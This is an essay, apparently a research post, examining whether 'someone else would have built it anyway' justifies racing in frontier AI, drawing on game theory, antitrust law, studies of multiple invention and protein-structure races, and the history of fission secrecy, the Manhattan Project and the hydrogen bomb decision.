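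Holding back alone is better evidence, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would lose by it. The Rupture Brief reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic's 14-day wait is a smaller sacrifice. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a dangerous level, in which case the waits would add 84 days in total.

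The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time. Investors did not seem alarmed by the first version. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh. One morning's trading proves little, but it does not support the idea that investors punish any company that slows down.

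An earlier failure to pause is also hard to interpret. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, asked all laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months, but none did. Felstead blames a lack of trust, since no laboratory could be confident that the others would follow. But Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks they would later pose. If he thought so at the time, assurances from rivals would not have persuaded Anthropic to pause.

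### Checking that rivals have slowed down

Developers can't reassure one another without some way to check what the others are doing. Checks that expose cheating quickly can be enough, even if they don't prevent it. In the assurance game above, Alder gets 1 if it holds back while Birch races. If an inspector would catch Birch within weeks, Alder could resume work after losing very little, and might get 1.8 instead. Alder should then hold back if it thinks the chance of Birch doing the same is above 17 percent, rather than above 50 percent.

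In a prisoner's dilemma, catching cheats isn't enough if they still end up better off. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from inside. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. In the first table, a penalty that cut the score for racing alone from 4 to 2.5 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, because each company would then prefer to hold back if the other did.

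Developers also have to agree on what to measure. Loss figures from different companies are hard to compare, partly because models divide text into fragments called tokens and each company does this differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose Alder's and Birch's models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. Alder divides the passage into 100 tokens and reports a loss of 0.90, while Birch divides it into 125 and reports 0.72. A rule against going below 0.75 would stop Birch but not Alder. Measuring loss per character would solve this, but each company also tests its models on its own private code.

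Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also argues that developers could make their loss look worse without weakening their models, and that a limit would lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. He would also track the capabilities of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

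Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents and how they allocate computing power. Such figures could help rivals as well as inspectors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing OpenAI's loss "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, that kind of information can make a race more dangerous. Independent evaluators could reduce this risk by reviewing the details and telling rivals only whether a company had kept its promises.

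### China

People who think American restraint would achieve little most often cite China. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026), Pachocki, the chief scientist, wants companies at home and abroad to cooperate, but warned that if one company slowed down alone, it could give control of the technology to those that did not. American companies that slowed down together could also lose control of it if Chinese developers overtook them.

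This objection limits how long American developers can safely hold back, but it doesn't justify racing one another in the meantime. It is a particularly weak defence of publishing a model's weights, because Chinese developers can download them too. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei prefers to restrict exports of advanced chips while seeking cooperation on safety.

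The two parts of this plan may conflict, since China could see the export controls as proof that the United States is trying to win a race. But the two governments can cooperate on some things without fully trusting each other. Amodei noted in November that the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is much less than an agreement to slow down, but both sides can benefit from it even if they keep competing.

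### Agreements between competitors

Competitors who agree to hold back may also break American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. As Felstead explains, courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, which lawyers call the rule of reason. But they condemn some agreements without considering any justification, usually including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint promise not to develop or release certain models looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

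The antitrust risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Alaga and Schuett propose in *Coordinated Pausing* that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. Felstead thinks antitrust law poses little threat if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but a serious one if the companies sign a formal agreement. If each instead signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the plan is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. The promises, inspections and penalties that would make a pause work are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

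A safety justification might not help in court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic, but companies would still face years of litigation and might have to pay three times the damages.

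Some critics suspect that companies exaggerate the problem. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". An exemption could let companies use safety as cover for ordinary collusion. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, and suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission explain which safety agreements courts should judge by the rule of reason.

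A law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead saw no sign in June that Congress was about to pass one. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the government could already require American companies to slow down with little preparation, starting with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. Such an order would bind both Alder and Birch, so neither would have to guess what the other would do.

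## Whether inventions come anyway

The excuse starts with the prediction that if Alder doesn't build the model, Birch will. Technological determinists think history supports the same kind of prediction for nearly every important invention, that if one inventor hadn't made it, another would have.

### The case for inevitability

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, defend a strong version of this view in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where any barriers people put in its way "only delay the inevitable". They argue that each technology depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses, and that physical constraints and economic incentives therefore lead every society to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order.

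They point out that isolated civilisations have developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, currency and standing armies, although Aztec civilisation had developed separately from his own for over 10,000 years. But this convergence can be very slow. People in Mesoamerica began to write more than 2,000 years after people in Mesopotamia did.

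The delay was much shorter in their AI example. From Nvidia's revenue they infer that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years later, in 2022. We can't tell from this how long the next company would have taken if OpenAI had not done it. AI developers also helped create the supply of computing power, since Nvidia made so many chips partly because they were buying them.

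Barnett and his co-authors conclude that people can only choose whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. They favour hastening it because they expect it to bring medical cures and great wealth.

Bostrom (2009) made a more careful claim in *The Future of Humanity*, which he called the technological completion conjecture. He proposed that as long as scientific and technological work does "not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He reasoned that neglected technologies become easier to develop as instruments and general understanding improve, until even a tiny effort is enough.

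The conjecture could be false in two ways. Some technology might be physically possible but too hard to develop however long people tried, or people might continue research for ever and still never build something they could have built. The conjecture doesn't apply if research stops, for example because civilisation collapses.

Bostrom left open when capabilities would arrive, in what order, and whether anyone would use them, so Alder can't cite the conjecture to defend releasing a model this year.

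### Inventions with more than one inventor

Cases where people independently invented the same thing are better evidence about timing. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them. According to AcaWiki's summary, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had collected more than 260 examples. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, he called multiple discovery "in principle the dominant pattern" in science and argued that discoveries made only once were what needed explaining.

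In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter took about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970 and searched for other people who had plausibly worked on each one independently. He found such people for 105 of the inventions (55 percent), counting serious attempts and workable descriptions as well as successes. For 72 inventions (38 percent), more than one inventor succeeded or came close.

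| Invention | Earlier inventor | Later inventor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Alexander Graham Bell, 14 February 1876 | Elisha Gray, 14 February 1876 | Hours |
| Aluminium smelting | Charles Martin Hall, 1886 | Paul Héroult, 1886 | Under a year |
| Integrated circuit | Jack Kilby, 1959 | Robert Noyce, 1959 | Under a year |
| Jet engine | Hans von Ohain, March 1937 | Frank Whittle, April 1937 | A month |
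| Steam turbine | Gustaf de Laval, 1882 | Charles Parsons, 1884, with a different design | 2 years |
| RSA encryption | Clifford Cocks, 1973, in secret | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| Transistor | Julius Lilienfeld, 1926, on paper only | Bell Labs, 1948 | 22 years |

The dates for the telephone and the integrated circuit are patent filing dates. Historians' dates can differ. Potter, for example, dates the first runs of the two jet engines to 1938 and 1939, which would make that gap about a year.

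RSA is a method of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out in 1970 that this was possible, and his colleague Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ kept both discoveries secret until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman found essentially the same method as Cocks in 1977. None of them knew of GCHQ's work, so their rediscovery is unusually good evidence that someone else would have done it. The case also shows that a capability can stay unavailable to the public for several years when its first discoverers keep it secret.

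Other apparent duplicates are weaker evidence. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanising rubber, but Hancock seems to have started only after he obtained a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how it was made. If Goodyear had kept his rubber to himself, Hancock might never have begun. Similarly, if a rival catches up by studying Alder's release, its success doesn't show that it would have caught up without the release.

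### Discoveries with only one finder

A list of duplicate inventions can't show how often duplication happens, because it leaves out inventions with only one inventor. If Ogburn and Thomas drew their 148 cases from 300 important inventions, about half of important inventions had a second inventor, but if they drew them from 15,000, only 1 percent did.

Counting duplicate discoveries can also understate how often someone else would have made the same discovery. Once someone publishes a discovery, people who could have made the same one read about it and work on something else. Merton thought many discoveries made by only one person would have been made by others too if publication had not cut their efforts short.

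*How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, gathers studies that look at whole fields instead of famous cases. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 percent said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 percent said it had already happened to their current project. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk per project was about 2.5 percent. The rate was far lower for American patents. Between 1998 and 2014, the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who invented something first. Even if every dispute involved a true duplicate, they amounted to about 0.02 percent of patents.

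Clancy then asked what would happen if a discoverer gave up. If the chance that someone else publishes the same idea stays constant at 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years is between 54 and 67 percent. So for a typical paper, the excuse would probably be false even over two decades.

But important ideas attract more people. If a discovery has a 10 percent chance of being made each year, the probability that nobody makes it within 20 years falls to 12 percent. Clancy concluded that the main body of human knowledge would have developed anyway, but that its finer details could have been different. The discoveries least likely to be made by someone else are those whose importance people recognise only afterwards, because few others are looking for them. Hinton's early work on neural networks may have been like this. Potter is less worried about such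 discoveries, because his sample includes some that people undervalued at first and its overall rate of duplication was still high. He considers this weak evidence.

Wars have separated scientists for long enough to test whether they make the same discoveries independently. During the First World War, citations to papers from the other side fell by 85 percent relative to their earlier share, and the topics of the two sides' papers grew less similar each year. The work of Soviet and American mathematicians also diverged during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he found that Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on problems of that kind. American mathematicians had not reproduced that work, even though it mattered to some of them and their research community was one of the largest and best funded in the world.

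Frontier models are more like the telephone than like a typical paper. Everyone in the industry knows that more capable models will be valuable, so several companies are always trying to build one. A particular training method or an unusual decision about release is more like one of Clancy's twigs.

### Races to solve a protein

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biology, where they could count nearly all the races between teams to solve the same protein structure. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by passing X-rays through crystals. Journals require them to deposit each finished structure in the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it hidden until publication, usually two to six months later. If a second team deposits the same structure during those months, both teams must have finished it without seeing the other's result.

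Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, identified 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5 percent. For the other 95 percent, no rival had a finished but unpublished structure when the team published. The number of potential replacements was higher than this count, which leaves out rivals who had started but not finished.

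Structural biologists greatly overestimated their competition when Hill and Stein surveyed 822 of them. Asked how likely a rival was to publish first after they had submitted a paper, they answered 27 percent on average, but the rate in the data was 3 percent. They also expected to lose 59 percent of their citations to the rival if that happened, but the actual loss was 21 percent. AI companies may judge their rivals better because they can test one another's released models, but they keep unreleased models as secret as structural biologists keep their unpublished work.

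Scientists who feared losing a race also worked less carefully. A second study by Hill and Stein, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), examined 20,434 newly solved protein structures. It used facts that scientists could have known beforehand, such as the organism a protein came from and how many papers had already discussed it, to predict how often other researchers would cite each structure. It then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

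| | Structures with high potential compared with low |
|---|---|
| Chance of a race | 3.8 percentage points higher, from a base of about 6 percent |
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | More than two months shorter, or about 11 percent |
| Quality of the structure | 0.7 standard deviations lower |

Important proteins might be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein controlled for molecule size, but the result barely changed. They also looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to solve a wide variety of structures and who cared less about publishing first. Quality fell less in these groups as potential rose. They also ran an experiment that randomly varied how competitive a project appeared to scientists from several fields. Those who thought they faced strong competition worked faster and did fewer quality checks. Together, these tests make it likely that competition itself lowered quality.

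Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the experiment, at about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate that rushed work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the data bank opened in 1971. Biologists could at least replace a poor structure with a better one, which a developer can't do with weights that people have already downloaded.

Even among the most sought-after proteins, only just over 10 percent were in one of these late races, so a project's value and the competitiveness of its field aren't enough to conclude that a rival will finish within a few months.

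### Technologies that people left alone

Determinists also have to explain why people have failed to develop some technologies despite strong incentives. Rick Korzekwa discussed three in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), which draws on case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger.

Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reduce global warming, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has largely prevented the necessary experiments. Italy banned nuclear power, and safety rules in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but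 nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by traditional methods.

Korzekwa's main doubt about these cases is that the people who could have acted might not have gained much by acting. A drug company can't charge for every life it saves by being early, and no country would receive all the benefits of a cooler planet. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists 11 other plausible cases, including human genetic engineering, but the group had not investigated them.

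In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, Matthijs Maas collected many more cases of delay or abandonment. The flying shuttle appeared in 1733, after people had been weaving for about 5,000 years. English investors ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas suggests that early choices about hardware and funding may have held back neural networks by decades. Such delays are hard to reconcile with the claim that technologies emerge soon after they become possible.

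Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint has been, because unbuilt technologies leave few records and historians tend to assume they would never have worked. He accepts that some would not have worked. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine, but poor batteries could explain it just as well. His longer list has about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need investigation. It also has the same defect as Ogburn and Thomas's list, since nobody knows how many technologies people have considered altogether.

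Barnett and colleagues anticipate some of these objections, arguing that countries could give up nuclear power because coal, oil and gas did nearly the same job, and that human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. In their view, restraint fails when a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military gains. They prefer to test the theory on nuclear weapons, but by Maas's count, countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered.

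This reply makes the theory more plausible but much narrower, since it no longer covers technologies in general. A determinist could also dismiss any new counterexample by saying that the gains must have been too small or too slow. Some of the evidence is also irrelevant. Barnett and his co-authors note that Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad, and that the American government's attempt to restrict strong encryption collapsed within five years. Both technologies already existed, so these failures show how hard it is to contain an invention, not that someone else would have invented it.

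Other critics objected to the idea that nobody directs technological development. Drago replied in *Technocalvinism* that people can still influence which technologies they develop. Jan Kulveit accepted that humanity is not very coordinated now but thought it was becoming more so. If so, past failures of restraint are a poor guide to the future.

### What made restraint last

Restraint seems to have lasted longest where strong norms supported enforceable rules. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would have lost its standing in medicine as well as its chance of regulatory approval. Regulators also had a reason to be cautious, because the public blames them for approving something dangerous but rarely for blocking something useful.

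Scientists' disapproval, more than cost, held back research on geoengineering, which is cheap compared with its benefits and which many governments could afford. The restraint was fragile because it depended on a small community of scientists who could make the subject unacceptable. In 2006 the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo, and within about two years the number of papers on geoengineering had risen more than twentyfold.

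| Feature | Where it supported restraint | Does frontier AI share it? |
|---|---|---|
| High cost | Nuclear power plants | Yes for training a model, much less for running a copy of released weights |
| Visibility | Nuclear power plants, which are obvious early in construction | Partly: data centres are large, but outsiders can't easily tell what they are computing |
| Few capable actors | Climate scientists, who could block research | Partly: few companies train frontier models, but they work in rival countries |
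| Strong norms and enforcement | Medical trials and nuclear safety | Only weakly so far |
| Little quick private profit | Geoengineering and some of the benefits of nuclear power | No |

The last row counts most against restraint in AI. Maas found that developers were more likely to give up projects that needed many years of work and had no profitable uses along the way. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each model while they build the next. Korzekwa adds that a taboo works best early, before people have invested their careers in a subject, and AI is long past that stage.

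Training is expensive and visible, and only a few companies do it, which could still help governments enforce a rule about it. These features would help far less with a model whose weights were already public. This matters for the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway, because a developer that publishes weights removes some of the obstacles that might have kept others from having the same capability.

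Limits on use can slow development too. Nuclear power was getting cheaper with each doubling of capacity until about 1970. Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn from building them. It is unclear whether this would happen with AI, because a company can keep improving a model that it uses only internally.

Partial restraint may also achieve less in AI than it did in nuclear power. If half as many countries build reactors, roughly half as many reactors could melt down. But if one sufficiently powerful AI system could endanger everyone, a single developer that carried on would be enough to cause the disaster, and the others' restraint would only delay it until that developer caught up.

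## Nuclear weapons decisions justified by a rival

Barnett and his co-authors prefer to test technological determinism on nuclear weapons. Historians can use the same cases to test the excuse that someone else would have done it, because governments have opened many of their archives, which makes it possible to compare what people believed about a rival with what the rival was doing. The French physicists who published their fission results in 1939 and the Americans who raced against a German bomb were badly mistaken about their competitors. President Harry Truman was right that the Soviet Union would try to build a hydrogen bomb, but that was a weaker justification for building an American one than he thought.

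### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. In 1935, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard suggested that nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. His colleagues in Britain thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. But in December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons can split uranium atoms, a process called fission. If each split atom released enough new neutrons to split others, a bomb might be possible.

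In February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group. He warned that physicists might have to stop publishing, and promised to cable if those in New York agreed on anything. Two days later, Enrico Fermi of Columbia University wrote to Joliot-Curie. Fermi said he was trying to understand fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

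Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing. Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy had been "Nuts!", but he agreed to go along with the majority, and they asked their journal to hold back their papers. At the end of March, Szilard and the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Two leading British physicists promised to help, a group in Washington agreed to withhold its results, and Niels Bohr drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait. In early April Joliot replied that he favored publishing now.

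Joliot had several reasons for publishing. He disliked scientific secrecy on principle, and he and his colleagues thought that nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. He also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement which, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, his group might lose the money it needed for research on nuclear power. The French also believed that the secret was already out, because an American news service had reported that the Washington group had detected neutrons. Szilard answered at once that these were a harmless by-product, not the neutrons that mattered for a chain reaction, but Joliot didn't change his mind.

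"Someone else would have published" is a fair defence of the first French paper, since Columbia had the same result within days. It fails for the second, which estimated how many neutrons each fission releases. By then the Americans who could have published were holding their papers back, and they released them only after Joliot refused to do the same. Joliot's group greatly overestimated its competition, as did the structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed. The French thought that scientists everywhere were working on the question, but Weart found that the only other group doing a similar experiment was at Columbia. If both groups would have preferred joint silence, they were in an assurance game and lacked a credible promise that the other would stay silent. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan to withhold papers more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

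Joliot's decision also sped up other people's work. The second paper appeared on 22 April and put the number of neutrons at between three and four (the true figure is about 2.5). It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson warned the British government, and three German physicists alerted theirs in two letters. Official research on nuclear energy began in both countries as a result, and the paper may have had a similar effect in the Soviet Union.

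Joliot could reasonably object that papers circulating privately in four countries would eventually reach Germany. But the agreement had to last only five months, until the outbreak of war in September led scientists in France, Britain and Germany to stop publishing on fission. German physicists might have made the measurement themselves in that time, though few laboratories had the skill and equipment.

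### Graphite, heavy water and the silence of American journals

The Americans eventually imposed secrecy on themselves. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite, a cheap form of carbon, would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, sided with Szilard in the end.

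Later that year German physicists measured the same quantity and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water instead but never obtained enough. Weart suggests that if Fermi had published, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed".

Historians disagree about this. Mark Walker, who studied the records of the German project, argued that German army officials knew from another physicist's work that very pure graphite might work, but judged it more expensive than heavy water from occupied Norway. If so, they would have learned little from Fermi's figure that they didn't already suspect. Other explanations of the German failure don't involve graphite. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, Samuel Goudsmit, who led the scientific side of the Allied investigation, thought the Germans had misunderstood the physics of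 a bomb, while the German scientists said they had only wanted to build a reactor. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, adds that Germany's failure to build a bomb isn't strong evidence that Allied secrecy worked, because the Germans might have learned of the Allied project and not believed it.

Withholding the figure probably kept the Germans from easily correcting a mistaken measurement. It is uncertain whether they would have built a reactor with it, and a bomb would also have required an enormous industrial effort that their government never attempted.

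In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a step towards making plutonium, without seeing its connection with bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks, and without government involvement, the committee controlled everything American scientists published on the subject. Breit promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates, so they would not lose credit for their discoveries.

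But readers could notice that the papers had stopped. In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov reported in an American journal that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. Ptak, a dealer in old science books, describes the paper as of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists. While serving in the air force in early 1942, Flerov looked through foreign journals for responses and found none. He also saw that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin that April, urging him to start a Soviet project.

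Flerov was right, but his letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies had been reporting on the British work since 1941. According to the historical website sakharov.space, Soviet work on a bomb began in February 1943, after intelligence showed how actively Britain and the United States were pursuing one. Flerov could infer from the journals' silence that the Americans took a bomb seriously, but not that graphite worked.

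### The race against Germany

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began largely because scientists and officials feared that Germany would have one first. They had good reasons. According to HistoryNet, German scientists had started uranium research two years before the Americans, and the Germans quickly rebuilt a heavy-water plant in Norway after the Allies damaged it. Houghton, a historian of American intelligence, writes that until 1944 the Americans believed the German project was well ahead of their own.

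The Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. They continued their research but never organised it on an industrial scale. The Allies mistook German interest in heavy water for evidence of progress, when the Germans depended on it because they had given up on graphite.

Some people in Britain may have known this much earlier. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, reports that a Norwegian source at the plant told the British in 1942 that the heavy water was going to a research institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig, which suggested scattered experiments rather than a single large programme. British analysts drew the same conclusion from German scientific journals, but did not share it with Washington at the time. Paul Rosbaud, a spy for British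 intelligence, is also said to have reported the German decision to give up on a bomb. *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* calls the book that made this claim "understandably, thinly documented". None of these hints could have ruled out a secret German programme.

The first firm evidence about Germany's bomb project came in November 1944, when Goudsmit's team captured scientists and papers in Strasbourg. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one "in a reasonable time".

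Starting the Manhattan Project was reasonable even though the belief behind it was false. In 1942 nobody could rule out a German bomb, and it would have been a catastrophe if Hitler had the only one. But that argument justified the work only while the danger was plausible. The first test took place in July 1945, more than two months after Germany surrendered.

### Rotblat leaves

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined the project from Liverpool, first thought about atomic bombs in 1939. "My fear was that someone would put the idea into practice", he wrote later, in a passage quoted by The Independent. "The thought that I would do it did not occur." He went to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, because he wanted the Allies to be able to deter Hitler from using one.

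*Rotblat Account*, an extract from his essay on leaving the project, describes two things that undermined this reason during 1944. In March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, which was then an ally. Rotblat also concluded that if a bomb was taking the Americans so long, with all their resources, the Germans were unlikely to build one first. He stayed for some months because, he says in the interview in *Joseph Rotblat*, he couldn't be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. When he learned towards the end of the year that they had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

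His departure, usually remembered as an act of integrity, also followed from the argument that had brought him there. He had joined because Germany might build a bomb, so he left when it became clear that it would not. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once that was clear.

Rotblat wondered why others who had feared Germany stayed on the project. The most common reason he heard was curiosity about whether the theory would prove right. These colleagues thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared damaging their careers. Rotblat thought that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how to use it.

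Of these reasons, only the one about Japan could justify building the bomb, and it needed a separate argument about how to end that war. None of them relied on a rival building one. An individual physicist could still have said that a colleague would do his work if he left, and this was probably true, since Rotblat's departure doesn't seem to have delayed anything. But that argument is only about replacing one employee, and the project was originally justified as a way to stop Hitler. People could switch to the argument about replacement without noticing that the more important, original justification no longer applied.

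Rotblat's colleagues also had little chance to learn from his example. When James Chadwick, who led the British scientists at Los Alamos, passed on Rotblat's wish to leave, the head of intelligence there showed him a file accusing Rotblat of planning to give atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Rotblat easily showed that much of it was invented, but he still had to promise not to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

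By then the project had helped to create a competitor, because the Soviet Union had started its own work after learning about the British and American effort. The race against Germany, which never built a bomb, contributed to the Soviet bomb.

### The committee that opposed the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Several American scientists and politicians, including the physicist Edward Teller, wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", as fast as possible, although nobody yet knew how to make one. An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to make light atoms fuse, and adding more fuel makes the explosion larger, limited only by the difficulty of delivering the bomb.

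The General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, met in late October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. They estimated that an imaginative and determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. All eight members present still opposed such an effort and explained why in two annexes.

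Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant, signed the majority annex, which said that the hydrogen bomb might become a weapon of genocide and that the United States should never produce it. They hoped that American restraint would set an example, but their case did not depend on that hope. They argued that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from building its own, and that the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.

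Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed the minority annex. Fermi, who had once dismissed Szilard's plea for secrecy, now called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". He and Rabi wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They argued that even without inspectors, other countries could probably detect the tests that any advanced programme would need.

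Both annexes challenged an assumption that people who use the excuse usually leave unstated, that the United States had to build a hydrogen bomb if the Soviets were going to. Whether it had to build one depended on what the bomb would add to the weapons the country already had.

Truman wasn't persuaded by the arguments against developing the hydrogen bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told him that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and that an American decision not to develop it would not stop others from doing so. On 31 January 1950, in a seven-minute meeting, he asked his advisers, "Can the Russians do it?" They all nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice.

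### What the Soviet Union was doing

Soviet scientists were studying the hydrogen bomb before Truman decided to pursue one. In June 1948 the physicist Igor Tamm and several of his students, including Andrei Sakharov, were investigating whether such a bomb was feasible, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) reports that by 1949 Soviet scientists had documented two of the three main ideas behind their later weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a spy who had worked at Los Alamos, had also given them information about early American research.

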